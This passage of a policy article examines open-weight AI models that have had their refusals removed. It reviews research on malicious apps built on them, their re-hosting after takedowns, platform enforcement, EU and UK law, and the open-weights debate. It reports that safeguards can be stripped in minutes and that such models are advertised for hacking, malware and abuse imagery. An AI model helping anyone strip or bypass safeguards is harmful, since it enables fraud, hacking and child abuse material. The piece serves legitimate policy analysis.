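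The 10a Labs researchers also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend a stripped model. A language model classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, meaning they could serve lawful or harmful purposes. General chatbots made up 37% of the total, and security tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each.

The malicious category was broad, covering hacking, fraud and malware but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include a good deal of sexual fiction. Only nine of the 1,643 applications were dedicated malware generators. All 1,643 applications together had about 11,600 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again. That is an average of about seven each, so most probably have few users.

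An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), found a much lower share. Two security professionals read the code and descriptions of 229 GitHub applications that used uncensored models and judged that 14 (6%) were built for malicious services, all of them sexual role-play or storytelling. They judged most of the others to be harmless programs for home use. The two studies used different categories and covered different periods, so the share may have risen. But the 6% figure deserves more weight than its age suggests because, unlike the 25%, it was checked by people.

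Lin and colleagues found more signs of harm on commercial websites. They confirmed that 52 web applications used uncensored open-weight models. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users, and journalists had reported that it offered prompts involving child sexual abuse. The researchers count sexual role-play as malicious in itself, though much of it presumably involves consenting adults and invented characters.

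They also searched three underground forums and found 32 listings about uncensored models. Twenty advertised applications, and in the others experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for the criminal chatbots sold on such forums. The listings show that some criminals use these models and teach others to, but they are poor evidence of how many do, because a gang with a good method has little reason to post it.

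The study's headline figures are less useful. Its total of 11,598 uncensored models includes some that never had safeguards. Almost half of the downloads it recorded went to ten models, and at least five of those were base models, which have not had the training that adds refusals. The most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had nearly 20 million downloads. Researchers and companies commonly build on base models, so these downloads are weak evidence of demand for models with their safeguards removed.

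### Why nobody can undo a release

Anyone with a copy of a public model can put it back online after the original is taken down. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the uncensored models they had identified on Hugging Face were also available on at least one of five other sites. Those sites have their own owners and rules, and no site can remove a copy from a private disk.

One account in the 10a Labs data had published 936 repackaged copies. The account and its models later disappeared from Hugging Face, but Garcia and colleagues say that further copies remain in circulation, though they don't give a number. 404 Media reports a more organised effort by users of Civitai, an image-model site. Civitai announced that it would ban models depicting real people, after pressure from payment companies. Users had already begun planning an archive, and they moved the models to Hugging Face, which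 ended up hosting about 5,000 of them.

Deletion can still reduce harm. Three accounts produced 52% of the repackaged copies, so removing a few prolific accounts would affect more of the supply than removing many small ones. But much of the repackaging is automated, and someone else could take it over. A teenager who finds nothing on the obvious site may give up, while a serious criminal will keep looking or will already have a copy.

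Small risks accumulate when a model's release is permanent. If all the users of a model together have a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster with it, the chance of at least one disaster in ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. The yearly chance may fall as people fix old software flaws and criminals move on to better models. But these changes don't reduce the harm from an image model trained on photographs of a particular child, which will still produce the same pictures in ten years.

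### How Hugging Face applies its rules

Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The policy is much less clear about models that have had their safeguards removed but have no stated purpose. According to Lin and colleagues, the site acts only when a user reports something.

In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a user's version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. On 11 November Stokel-Walker reported that the same user still had another version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed on the site, which people could download after accepting some conditions. The user claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other people were still advertising models for offensive hacking, and the makers of one claimed to have tested it on producing ransomware. Hugging Face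 did not respond when asked why it had removed one such model and left others.

This unevenness extends beyond hacking. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on the site explicitly for making pornographic images of female celebrities, which the content policy also forbids.

Better enforcement would close some of these gaps, but a rule about purpose is hard to apply to a file that can serve almost any purpose. If the uploader deletes "for offensive cyber" from the name, the weights remain just as useful to a criminal. A ban on all stripped models would be simpler, but it would also cover the ones that novelists and security testers use. The developer of the removal program told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine".

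Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he distinguishes this from a large site offering systems without safeguards to everyone. Of the invented groups above, stricter rules would mostly affect the petty fraudsters and the ordinary users. They might also reduce the number of people who drift into more serious crime because the tools are so easy to find.

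GitHub, where people share the removal programs, has a similar rule. According to The Irish Times, it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows code that others could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value. When GitHub restricts something, it usually puts the material behind a login, and GitHub says in its guidance that it doesn't aim to remove every copy of material with both good and bad uses.

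### What EU and UK law cover

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document how they trained them, among other duties. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the Act's term for dangers on a very large scale. According to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law firm's blog, this depends on the individual case, but regulators will generally presume a significant change if the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

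Few modifications come close to the threshold. Freshfields, another law firm, explains that when the original figure is unknown, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ calculations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. A gaming card that performs 10¹⁴ calculations per second would take more than ten years to reach the lower threshold. The *Financial Times* removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without special hardware. In ten minutes, that gaming card would perform about two millionths of the calculations needed to reach the lower threshold.

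The threshold measures how much work went into a modification, and removing refusals takes very little. The guidelines leave room for individual judgement, so someone could argue that a stripped model carries more systemic risk however little work it took. The European Commission's *General FAQ* weakens that argument because it describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances and names the one-third threshold as the test.

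Even a modifier who did cross the threshold would normally have to document only the modification, its training data and its copyright policy. If the model poses systemic risk, however, the modifier takes on all the duties that come with that status and must notify the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. For nearly all models with their safeguards removed, the original developer is therefore the only party with provider duties under the Act.

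The British approach to child sexual abuse imagery depends on what a tool is for, not on how much computation went into it. Making or possessing such images is a crime in the UK whatever software produced them. In the Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, the government proposed a further offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted to create this material. The maximum sentence would be five years. Under such an offence, police could act against someone who has a model trained on a particular child's photographs, even if they find no abuse images.

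The proposed offence would not cover a stripped language model, or an ordinary image model that nobody has adapted for this purpose. Fraud, hacking and threats are crimes with or without AI, so the law can punish people who use a stripped model to commit them. But the law does little to limit how many people have one.

### The dispute over open weights

Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so a government that wanted to prevent this would have to restrict the release of the original models. In July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and other companies published an open letter defending open weights. It had 25 corporate signatories at launch, according to Lichtenberg (2026), and 77 within three days, according to PPC Land. By 3 August it had more than 270.

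The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), defends open-weight models on economic and security grounds. Its economic case is that start-ups, universities and hospitals can adapt these models without training their own or depending on one supplier. On security, the signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to find and repair weaknesses. They also argue that outsiders can examine open models and improve their safeguards, while relying on a few closed systems would expose everybody to the same failures. They concede that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

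Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied three days later in a post on the company's website. He denied that Anthropic had ever called for a ban and described open-weight models without dangerous abilities as a public good. He argued that stopping American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because the people who misuse models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, along with tighter controls on chip sales to China and on large-scale distillation.

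Amodei and the signatories agree that nobody can recall a released model. They disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, especially in biology, where an attacker might be able to make a dangerous virus quickly while vaccines and other defences take years. He wants to settle the question by testing instead of relying on either side's assumptions.

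The answer probably depends on the kind of harm. The signatories have a good case on software flaws, because a defender with the same model can find a flaw first and fix it. They have almost no case on abuse imagery, because having the model does nothing to protect a child. Both sides also have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and the signatories include companies that sell chips or host open models. One of them, Venice, commissioned a model with its safeguards removed and sells access to uncensored models, as Garcia and colleagues report.

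Open models have many lawful uses. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists analysing sensitive data, regulated work and authorised security testing. Hugging Face's investigation of its own breach is a good example of the last. It used Chinese open-weight models after closed models had refused to help. But the public accounts don't mention models with their safeguards removed, so the episode is better evidence for the value of open weights than for the value of removing refusals.

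Small benefits add up just as small risks do. If each of the 990,000 ordinary users in the invented example gained $200 a year from a stripped model, they would gain $198 million in total, well above the $111 million of harm. But that harm would fall mostly on other people, so the models would still not be contained. Many users could also get much of the benefit from an unaltered open-weight model. A novelist whose crime scenes a model refuses to write gains from removing the safeguards, but someone who only wants help with emails or programming may gain nothing.

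Testing before release would come at the last point when anyone can still withhold a model, but tests of open-weight models would have to include versions with the refusals removed. Testing would also have to be global, as Amodei acknowledges, because if one country holds back a model, a developer elsewhere can still release a similar one. The industry proposals he welcomes would entirely exempt less capable models, which are probably most of the models that people now run on laptops, including the image generators behind the abuse that the IWF has documented.
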